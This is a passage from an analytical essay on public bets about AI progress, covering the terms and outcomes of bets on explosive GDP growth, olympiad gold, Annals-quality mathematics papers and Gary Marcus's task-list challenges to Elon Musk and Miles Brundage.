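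These rules slightly favor MacAskill's side. His side wins immediately if the bureau's first estimate is 15.6%, even if the bureau later lowers it to 14%. The wording "any BEA release" suggests that his side also wins if the bureau first reports 14% and then raises the figure to 15.6% while the bet is open. A low estimate cannot end the bet before the first figures for the last quarter of 2033 come out in early 2034.

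The payments rise with consumer prices from August 2026. If prices rose 25% by the time the bet ended, Ho would owe Albanie $125,000 instead of $100,000. Indexing keeps inflation from eroding the stakes but, unlike Barnett's growth bets, doesn't match what the money could have earned in the stock market. It also doesn't account for how much $100,000 would matter to someone living through an AI boom.

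Nobody has put money aside. The five people describe the bet as an honor commitment backed by reputation, so they don't have to lock up $300,000 for more than seven years. The payments run in pairs, so each winner relies on one particular person to pay, and nobody has to cover anyone else's default. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. The wording in the terms, "a charity he chooses", could refer to either man.

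If the bureau abandons the series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter will decide. But the parties left the choice of arbiter for later, when they may be arguing about the result and each will want someone sympathetic. They also have no rule for what happens if one of them dies, whereas Caplan and Barnett's growth bet ends without payment in that case.

### Could human-level AI arrive without the growth?

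Moll could win his bet even if AI advances rapidly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), he and the economist Alex Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and say its abilities are already exploding. They still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% would be a more reasonable baseline. Even growth of 4.7% a year would double the economy in 15 years, while 16.6% would make it ten times as large.

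Moll and Imas accept that ordinary growth theory permits an explosion, but argue that one would require five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things AI has automated.
- The extra output finds buyers, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

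If these five were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 72% chance for the probability of all five to reach the bet's 20%. Assuming independence probably understates the chance of growth, because an AI good enough to automate research would also make fast automation elsewhere more likely.

The condition on spending is stricter than it may look, because growth in real GDP is roughly an average of the growth rates of all goods and services, weighted by what people spend on each. If AI automates goods and services that make up half of all spending, and output of the rest grows 2% a year, the automated half has to grow 28% a year for GDP to grow 15%. If the automated part makes up only a fifth of spending, it has to grow 67%. Automation also tends to make things cheaper, and if people respond by spending more on things that AI can't produce, the automated part's weight shrinks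 as its output grows.

Human-level AI, if that means matching people at mental work, could easily leave such a slow part. People would still have to put up buildings, care for patients and empty dishwashers. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone on which Barnett never changed his mind. Companies would also need time to reorganize around the new systems. If human-level AI arrived in 2032, it would have less than two years to affect the GDP figures.

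Demand could hold growth back as well. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would shift output from consumption toward investment. The consumer market would shrink relative to the economy, and so would the profits that pay for further AI innovation. GDP could also miss part of the benefit. If an AI gave everyone excellent medical advice for almost nothing, people would be much better off, but little of the gain would appear as spending.

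*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, shows what it might take to reach the threshold. It models three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the substantial one, GDP rises by 8% by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The scenarios illustrate different assumptions, so they don't give a probability that MacAskill's side will win.

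Their extreme scenario suggests that very fast growth might not require AI to match people at everything. It also shows how demanding the bet is, because the 15% is growth in total GDP, while the bet uses GDP per person. If the population grew by 0.5% that year, GDP per person would grow by only 14.4%, and MacAskill's side would still not have won.

Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Almost all of that range is below the threshold, so someone could accept Amodei's forecast and still bet with Moll. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% a year or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that technologists and economists stay far apart even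 when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI.

The terms don't require AI to cause the growth, so the condition could in principle also be met for other reasons. The US economy last grew this fast while mobilizing for the Second World War.

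## Two bets on mathematics: olympiad gold and research papers

Bets on mathematics avoid many of the measurement problems that complicate bets on the economy. A proof is either right or wrong, and experts can usually agree on which. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students, marks every answer and sets a minimum score for a gold medal. Research is harder to bet on because someone also has to decide whether a correct proof is important.

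In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published competing forecasts about AI winning olympiad gold, which was also one of the seven milestones in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. In 2025 Besiroglu made another bet, with the mathematician Daniel Litt, on whether AI could write first-rate research papers.

### Two forecasts for the olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would change the world. Christiano expected the change to show up in the economy first, and gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10%. Yudkowsky thought that powerful AI could arrive with much less warning and kill everyone. That made it hard to find a bet, because if he was right, everyone might be dead before it could be paid. In November 2021 they found a question they could settle much sooner: how well AI would do at the olympiad by 2025.

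Contestants at the olympiad get six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes the forecasts for the contests of 2022 to 2025:

- **Gold medal.** Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of these contests could win gold in it. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.
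- **Hardest problem.** Christiano gave a 4% chance that such an AI could solve the hardest problem of the contest. Yudkowsky gave no figure.

Christiano, who had competed in the olympiad, was more confident that AI would fail to solve the hardest problems than that it would fail to win gold. He had raised his probability for gold after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical, four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and an AI would have four chances to get an easy set. Still, his 8% over four contests is about 2% per contest, and Yudkowsky's 16% is about 4%.

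Yudkowsky spent less time on his figure and said he would need to look into it before going higher. The IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI developers, requires the AI to be open source before the contest starts. Yudkowsky called this condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and his 16% was the probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

### What they staked

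Neither man put up money. Christiano proposed that the winner should gain credibility, which he measured in bits. One bit doubles the weight an observer gives to one forecaster relative to the other. The number of bits depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two men gave to what happened.

If an AI won gold, the ratio would be

0.16 / 0.08 = 2,

so Yudkowsky would gain one bit. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be

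0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1,

and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally would come to trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times as much without one.

As with a bet for money, each man could expect to gain by his own estimate. Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano's was about 0.04. Both amounts were small because both men thought gold unlikely. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if an AI won gold, so he invited him to state a higher probability in advance. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold and lost more than 0.4 bits if none did. After an exchange of emails, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

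One reader thought doubling anyone's weight over a single question was far too much, especially since neither man had studied the question closely, and suggested a factor of 1.05 instead. Christiano agreed that his figures were unreasonable as a recommendation and moved them to a footnote.

Christiano also described how a gold medal would change his view of AI in general. A reader later recalled him saying that gold by 2025 would raise his probability of artificial general intelligence by 2040 to 40%. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he would change his view in the same direction, but by less, if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

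### Gold without the hardest problem

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Both scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold that year. Christiano had given this outcome an 8% chance, and it earned Yudkowsky his one bit.

In 2022, a commenter who had won an olympiad silver medal and served on the jury of a similar contest came close to predicting this outcome. He pointed to the 2015 olympiad, whose five easiest problems included two in geometry that a program could solve by brute calculation. A specialized AI could score 35 points on such a paper, he wrote, without being anywhere near solving problem 6, which was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. The 2025 systems also scored 35 points and missed problem 6, again in combinatorics, but they were general language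 models rather than specialized solvers.

Christiano had written a rule in advance for deciding which problem counted as the hardest. He would normally use problem 6, but would switch to problem 3 if problem 6 was in geometry, or if problem 3 was in combinatorics and problem 6 in algebra. He expected geometry to be comparatively easy for programs, so a geometry problem would have been a poor test even if students found it very hard. He would have preferred to choose after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure.

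The rule matters most for 2024, when AlphaProof, a specialized Google DeepMind system that writes proofs a computer can check, solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Problem 6 was in algebra and problem 3 was in combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 3. Under the usual numbering, solving problem 6 would have fulfilled the event Christiano gave a 4% chance. Google's systems also exceeded the contest's time limits, which Christiano's forecast assumed would apply. Overall, the systems scored 28 points, enough for silver.

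Under the rule, problem 6 counts as the hardest for 2025 because problem 3 was in number theory. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's model solved problem 6, so the hardest-problem forecast did not come true in either year.

Some traders on Manifold had suggested giving OpenAI's o3 model the 2024 problems after the event and counting a high score as gold. Others replied that a model built after the contest could have seen the solutions in its training data. Christiano settled the argument by writing that he would judge only the 2025 contest, since his criterion was an AI built before it. Yudkowsky's wording, about a capability existing by the end of 2025, was looser. This difference could have changed the result if a model had appeared in autumn 2025, but OpenAI's and Google's models existed in July and worked on new problems.

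The olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, and its president confirmed the result, while OpenAI gave each of its proofs to three former medalists, who had to agree on the mark. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a score depends heavily on conditions such as how long the system gets, what help it has and whether somebody picks the best of many attempts. He declined to comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method beforehand. His caution applies mostly to OpenAI. Although Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints, human contestants prepare in much the same way.

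Both forecasters had thought gold was unlikely, but some early traders disagreed. One trader described betting the price on Manifold down from 58% to 40%, still more than twice Yudkowsky's figure. The market was new and behaved oddly at first, so the price is weak evidence of what informed people believed. However, many people at the time underestimated progress in mathematics. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work, recalled that in 2021 he had forecast a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025 and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

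### Did the gold medal show anything new?

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the medal revealed little about what AI could do. It based this on difficulty ratings of the six problems by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | Solved by both models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
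| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 olympiad had only one hard problem, which was among the three hardest since 2000. No problem had a difficulty rating between 25 and 50, the range in which the models could have shown a new ability without an enormous advance.

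Earlier systems had solved problems about as hard as the five easier ones. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 2025 problem rated 25 when given four attempts.

The proofs contained few surprises either. Problem 3 asks about functions that satisfy a divisibility condition, and the models got most of the way to the answer by substituting prime numbers, an obvious first step. In problem 1, a person can see that removing a line along one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Chen's solution covers this step in one sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. No language model even found the right final answer to problem 6.

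Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, because each had only one submission per problem and neither left a logical gap in any of its five proofs. Avoiding such gaps is harder than getting a numerical answer right, because no program can check a proof written in ordinary language.

OpenAI's researchers said that their model had not been built for the olympiad, and that its general techniques would also work on other tasks whose answers are hard to verify. The difficulty ratings could not show whether this was true. If it was, the method was more important than the five problems. But OpenAI disclosed little about how the method worked, so outsiders had to take much of this on trust.

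The unusual paper also affects how much credit Yudkowsky deserves. On a normal paper, a system that could solve problems rated 25 but not 35 would have got about four right, for 28 points. That is below the 2025 threshold, although the threshold moves with the paper's difficulty. Christiano's 8% already allowed for this kind of luck, so it doesn't excuse his forecast. But it is a reason to treat one medal as a small piece of evidence about their wider disagreement, as the one-bit score does.

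### The $500 bet with Michael Vassar

The gold result also settled a bet for real money. In 2023 a LessWrong user bet $500 that an AI would win olympiad gold. Michael Vassar, a former president of the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, took the other side. They used the resolution criteria from a Metaculus question, except for its requirement that the AI be open source. If they disagreed about the result, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would decide.

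A reader worried that the AI would have seen the problems before. The Metaculus wording addressed this by accepting only the most recent olympiad at the time of the attempt. Another reader wanted to exclude any AI trained on old contest problems, but contestants practice on those too, and some know hundreds of them.

When AlphaProof reached silver in 2024, the LessWrong user wrote that he was now very likely to win. The 2025 results met the terms. The models attempted that year's problems, Google had official grading, and it did not matter that the models were closed. Nobody asked Mowshowitz for a decision, but it would have been an easy one.

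The bettor thought that gold would mean much more than $500, because once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. A former member of South Korea's olympiad team disagreed. He pointed out that an olympiad problem has a solution of about a page, which a student can find within hours, and that contestants know a solution exists. A researcher may have to find out whether a statement is true before trying to prove it. Someone else replied that this only doubles the work for a machine, which can look for a proof and a disproof at the same time.

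In the same discussion, Christiano estimated that the hardest research problems take 100 to 1,000 times as long as olympiad problems. Just after the gold medals, Litt similarly compared the average of an hour and a half that contestants spend on each problem with the months or years that good research takes, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). At an hour and a half per olympiad problem, Christiano's estimate works out to 150 to 1,500 hours, or roughly one to nine months of full-time work.

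Litt listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the obstacles. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not."

### Litt's bet on research papers

By then, Litt had bet money on the question. He works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, and in March 2025 he started a thread on X that mocked exaggerated claims about AI by saying it would do your job and smell flowers for you too. He expected AI to do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner and proposed a bet.

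Besiroglu bet $250 against Litt's $750 that by 2030 AI would be able to write papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, according to Be Giant's August 2026 interview *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. At these odds, Besiroglu needed a 25% chance of winning to break even, and Litt needed 75%. Besiroglu was now backing fast progress, whereas he had backed slow progress in the longer of the bets he and Barnett offered in 2022, which had the same odds.

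Litt told Besiroglu that AI would quite likely be involved in a paper of this quality by the deadline, but was unlikely to produce one by itself.

The Manifold question that Besiroglu opened on their bet, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), gives the most detailed version of the terms. It specifies number theory, a March 2030 deadline and a budget of $100,000 per paper for running the AI. Litt gave two briefer descriptions later, one in the interview and one in an early 2026 statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*.

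| Term | Besiroglu, 2025 | Litt in Marginal Revolution | Litt in Be Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Number theory | Mathematics in general | Number theory |
| Standard | *Annals* papers of 2025 | The best few papers of 2025 | *Annals* papers of 2025 |
| Human help | No detailed guidance on the mathematics | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Cost | Up to $100,000 of computing per paper | Comparable to human experts | Not mentioned |
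| Judge | Litt | Litt | Litt |

The largest difference is in the standard. One trader estimated that the *Annals* publishes around 40 papers a year, so "the best few" papers of 2025 would be a considerably higher standard than a typical paper in the journal. That version partly makes up for this by covering a wider field, since an AI could succeed in any branch of mathematics.

The two descriptions of cost are more similar than they seem. Litt explained in the comments on Manifold that the $100,000 was a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. Besiroglu set the figure with no adjustment for inflation, so the limit becomes slightly stricter every year.

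A trader asked whether a single success would be enough, given the plural "papers", and Besiroglu posted ChatGPT's reading of his terms. Litt gave his own answer, which was that the bet was about a capability, so the AI had to be able to repeat its success. He regarded the bet as a proxy for whether the best models had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians. As an exception, he said traders should expect the question to resolve to yes if an AI autonomously proved "the Riemann hypothesis or something" before 2030.

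Litt wasn't sure how to judge the bet if AI could write excellent papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. Like Caplan, he was both a bettor and the judge. He promised to decide unclear cases in Besiroglu's favor, which removes most of the worry about a conflict of interest.

### What the traders expected

In April 2026, Manifold traders gave a 63% chance that AI would meet the terms. Earlier, one trader had put the probability in single digits because models at the time made serious mistakes on any nonstandard question, and an *Annals* paper might need 25 pages of original reasoning without a serious mistake. Another had feared that a company would exaggerate, since hundreds of billions of dollars were available to anyone who appeared to make a large advance, and that the public might never find out how much human guidance had gone into the result.

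A third trader calculated that if an *Annals* paper cost $100,000, a year's worth of the journal would cost $4 million. He guessed that 100 times that output would be worth more than a year of all human mathematical research, and it would cost $400 million, a small sum for a large AI company. He concluded that a yes would almost amount to an economic and scientific explosion.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that a system able to produce some *Annals* papers could produce every kind. Another trader noted that an AI could write an *Annals* paper by disproving a conjecture. It could also write one by searching for constructions, which are specific mathematical objects, with properties that experts had thought unlikely. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, was already finding new constructions by writing and improving programs.

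The first major results of 2026 came this way. In May, OpenAI published a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) announced ten more results, each resolving or making substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, called them a big advance "in terms of constructions." He also said the system had drawn on more than a century of theory built by people, and he rejected talk of it replacing mathematicians.

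### The terms against the results of 2026

Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, said he would recommend the unit distance proof for the *Annals* without hesitation, according to reporting summarized in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). His opinion is stronger evidence that AI can reach the required quality than a company's description of its own work. But the conjecture is in discrete geometry, while Besiroglu's wording requires number theory, and one proof does not establish that the AI can do this repeatedly.

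The August results help with repetition, and OpenAI said each cost less than $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

That omission matters for the budget. Traders had asked whether the $100,000 limit applied only to the successful run or to the average cost of getting a paper, with failures included. If failures count, the company could make 50 attempts at $2,000 each for every success, so a 2% success rate would have been enough. The ten results could fall within the limit even if the system failed most of the time, though OpenAI's figures don't show that the results met it.

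Cost is a much bigger problem for OpenAI's next result. On September 8, it announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up." This resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* gives a total of 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a cost of more than $40 million, 400 times Litt and Besiroglu's limit.

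The $40 million works out at about $300 per million tokens, so the estimate depends on a high price for a model that the public can't buy. Even at $30 per million, the work would have cost $3.9 million. To fit the budget, the price would have had to be about 77 cents per million or less.

It is also unclear whether the Navier–Stokes result was autonomous. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The bet rules out "detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics research" but does not specify who should choose the problem. The result could count as autonomous if the mathematicians only picked the problem and started the agents, but not if they told the agents which approach to follow.

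The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026 shows the difficulty with autonomy most clearly. The hypothesis belongs to number theory and was the example Litt had given as an exception. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge described guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude's contribution was large, but the bet excludes the kind of guidance Alpöge gave.

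Alpöge also had no ordinary paper to submit to a journal. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, recounts that Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At two minutes a page, a mathematician would need about four years of full-time work to read it.

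A correct proof is therefore not necessarily a good paper. Readers of an *Annals* paper should be able to learn why the theorem is true and use the ideas elsewhere. The checkers established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody could learn much from 17 million lines of code. Litt's exception mentioned only an autonomous proof, so it might have excused the missing paper. Alpöge's guidance would then be the only obstacle to meeting the exception.

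| Result in 2026 | Field | Main gap against Besiroglu's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof, May | Discrete geometry | Outside number theory, and a single result |
| Ten results, August | Mostly outside number theory | Reported cost leaves out failed attempts |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Fluid equations | Far over budget |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Number theory | Human guidance, and no readable paper |

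AI results have met each condition separately, but no result in the table clearly meets them all. Combining the strengths of different results would be unfair to Litt, because if one AI writes cheap papers on geometry and another helps to prove an enormous theorem in number theory, neither has produced a cheap, autonomous paper on number theory. But it would also be odd to expect these gaps to remain until March 2030.

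### Litt's early concession

Litt changed his mind in stages. In the early 2026 statement, he wrote that he expected to lose and that he had misjudged even the existing models. He still considered them less original than the best human mathematicians, and wondered whether a model could invent a fundamental new concept or ask the right question. But he doubted that any part of research was permanently beyond them.

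Litt conceded in early August 2026, days after OpenAI announced its ten results and more than three and a half years before the deadline. Like Barnett, he did not wait for the terms to be met. He told Be Giant that the condition "still has not happened" but that he expected it to happen very soon. By conceding early, he gave up a small chance of winning $250 and avoided having to decide, as judge, how much guidance or how narrow a specialty would be acceptable.

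Litt had been wrong about how quickly AI would improve, and also about how it would do so. He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, he said, the models' good work covers "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. The models still lack many human skills, but their extensive knowledge and other strengths often make up for this. This makes his bet a weaker proxy than he had intended, because Besiroglu could win it fairly while top mathematicians still had the advantage in most kinds of research.

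After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky said people could reasonably have asked whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He argued that the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. One week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

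His argument answers the worry that companies choose their successes afterwards. It does less to show that AI can do mathematics without help, since Alpöge chose the approach and guided the search. Proving a famous theorem also doesn't test the abilities that Litt thought were still missing. In *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026), Litt wrote that AI systems were autonomously resolving major open questions, but were arguably still worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results. He advised mathematicians not to plan their careers around those weaknesses, because the models were improving faster than universities could adapt.

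## Gary Marcus's offers to Elon Musk and his bet with Miles Brundage

Gary Marcus argues that current AI lacks the breadth and reliability of human intelligence. An AI can excel at mathematics and still fail at things most adults do easily, so he proposes bets on how many of several unrelated tasks AI will be able to do by a certain date. He offered Elon Musk such a bet in 2022 and got no answer. At the end of 2024, he agreed to a bet with a longer list of tasks with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

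### The 2022 offer

At the end of May 2022, Musk wrote on Twitter that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he turned this into five things that he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

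1. Watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries doesn't count.
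5. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. Two years later, Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, since three separate systems would not be general. He dated the change and called it a clarification, but it makes the test harder, so Musk could have objected if he had already accepted the bet.

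Marcus gave several reasons for expecting to win. Since 2015, Musk had been promising self-driving cars within a couple of years. AI trained on huge amounts of data did well in common situations but badly in rare ones, which a person can often reason through. Intelligence also has many parts, and Marcus thought deep learning, the dominant technique, was good at recognizing objects but not at planning or understanding language. He doubted that seven years would be enough to invent the missing techniques and make them work together.

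The point about rare situations has held up better than the one about technique. In 2025, GPT-4o still drew bears with two heads when asked for three, but general language models, which are products of deep learning, won olympiad gold the same year.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake and others joined, bringing the pool to $500,000 within days, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on Long Bets, alongside the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, said that passing the tests would be real progress, and a conference offered to host a debate. Musk did not respond.

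Barnett put the five criteria on Metaculus. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) reported that the forecasts there in June 2022 favored the side Musk would have taken. Scott Alexander remarked that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by taking Musk's place.

### The offers of 2024 and 2026

In April 2024 Musk made a bolder forecast, guessing that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year," meaning the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this. Moments later, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the amount to $10 million. Musk again did not respond.

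Marcus's 2024 letter had no list of tasks like the one from 2022, so even if Musk had accepted, the two men would still have had to agree on what "smarter than any one human" meant. The phrase could reasonably mean that AI must beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best novelist at writing novels, or only that it must do better than any one person on a broad exam.

On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) called this the old prediction with the date quietly moved back. Marcus had offered Musk another $1 million and again got no reply.

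### What silence can and cannot show

Wadhwa and Marcus argued in 2022 that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. As they pointed out, $500,000 was a trivial sum for him. That makes his refusal harder to interpret, because he had little reason to spend time negotiating for money he would barely notice. He might also have disliked the criteria or not wanted to give a critic more publicity.

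A rough calculation shows how little silence reveals. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Musk is sincerely confident and that he is bluffing. Musk gets a great many public challenges, so suppose he would ignore this one 95% of the time if he were confident and 99% of the time if he were bluffing. After he ignores it, the chance that he was confident is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 49%,

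down from 50%. The percentages are guesses, but silence can only be strong evidence against people who would normally answer.

Musk's silence also doesn't show which of his forecasts were better. He ignored the offer of a bet in 2022, which forecasters thought he would win, and another in 2024, which he would very likely have lost. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded Musk's 2024 forecast "mostly false," but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate.

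Musk did not respond to Marcus's offers, so he put nothing at risk. Each time a date passed, he could make a new forecast without losing money on the old one.

Even if Musk had accepted and lost, he might not have paid. The writer Sam Harris says that Musk lost a bet with him about the number of COVID cases in the United States, refused to pay and attacked him personally, though this is only Harris's account (Astral Codex Ten, *Links For January 2025*, 2025). Kelly's offer would have avoided this problem, because both sides of a Long Bet pay at the start.

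### The terms with Brundage

Brundage had spent six years at OpenAI, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, before he left in October 2024. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks, slightly shortened, are:

1. **Movies.** Follow a new mainstream movie without reading reviews, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about characters and plot twists.
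2. **Novels.** Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text.
3. **Biographies.** Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries, without obvious hallucinations.
4. **Games.** Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. **Briefs.** Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without making up any cases.
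6. **Code.** Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, on the same conditions as in 2022.
7. **Books.** Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction with little or no human involvement.
8. **Screenplays.** Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement.
9. **Discoveries.** Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement.
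10. **Proofs.** Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The bet's list includes four of Marcus's five criteria from 2022. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and other physical tasks because they did not want the bet to depend on robot hardware, which Brundage had followed less closely.

The loser will donate to a charity that the winner chooses. Brundage would give $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. A panel that both accept will decide who wins, but the published terms don't name the judges. The panel has broad discretion, can consult anyone and can take months to decide.

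Ten completely separate systems would not count, although developers may adapt a system to each task. Marcus and Brundage compared this to a person studying movies and screenplays before writing a screenplay. They set no limit on the number of systems and left the judges to decide how general the successful ones are. Two systems that did five tasks each would probably be acceptable, but five systems that did two tasks each could be disputed.

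A task can count even if nobody has tried it, as long as AI could have done it by the end of 2027 with modest resources. Marcus and Brundage suggested a limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage therefore doesn't lose a task just because no company saw a market for it. This works well for code or proofs, since the judges could test a December 2027 model in 2028. It works less well for books, because if nobody has produced a great AI novel, the judges would have to commission one or guess whether AI could have written it.

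### Working out the odds

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even at

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%.

Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even on average. He and Brundage warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they said reflected Brundage's strong confidence.

A footnote complicates the 91%. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 in any case and the bet decides only who chooses the charities. If he would have given the $20,000 to his favorite charity anyway and sees no value in Marcus's choice, his break-even point is still 91%, because he trades control of $20,000 for a chance to control $22,000. But suppose he thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does half as much good. He then breaks even when

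22,000p + 11,000(1 − p) = 20,000,

which gives p ≈ 82%. The closer their tastes in charities, the less the odds reveal about his confidence.

A 91% chance of eight successes in ten requires a very high chance on each task. If the tasks are independent and each has probability p, the chance of at least eight is

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

This reaches 91% when p is about 89%. The table compares ten independent tasks with ten tasks that all succeed or fail together.

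| Chance on each task | At least eight, if independent | At least eight, if all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 60% | 17% | 60% |
| 70% | 38% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 89% | 91% | 89% |
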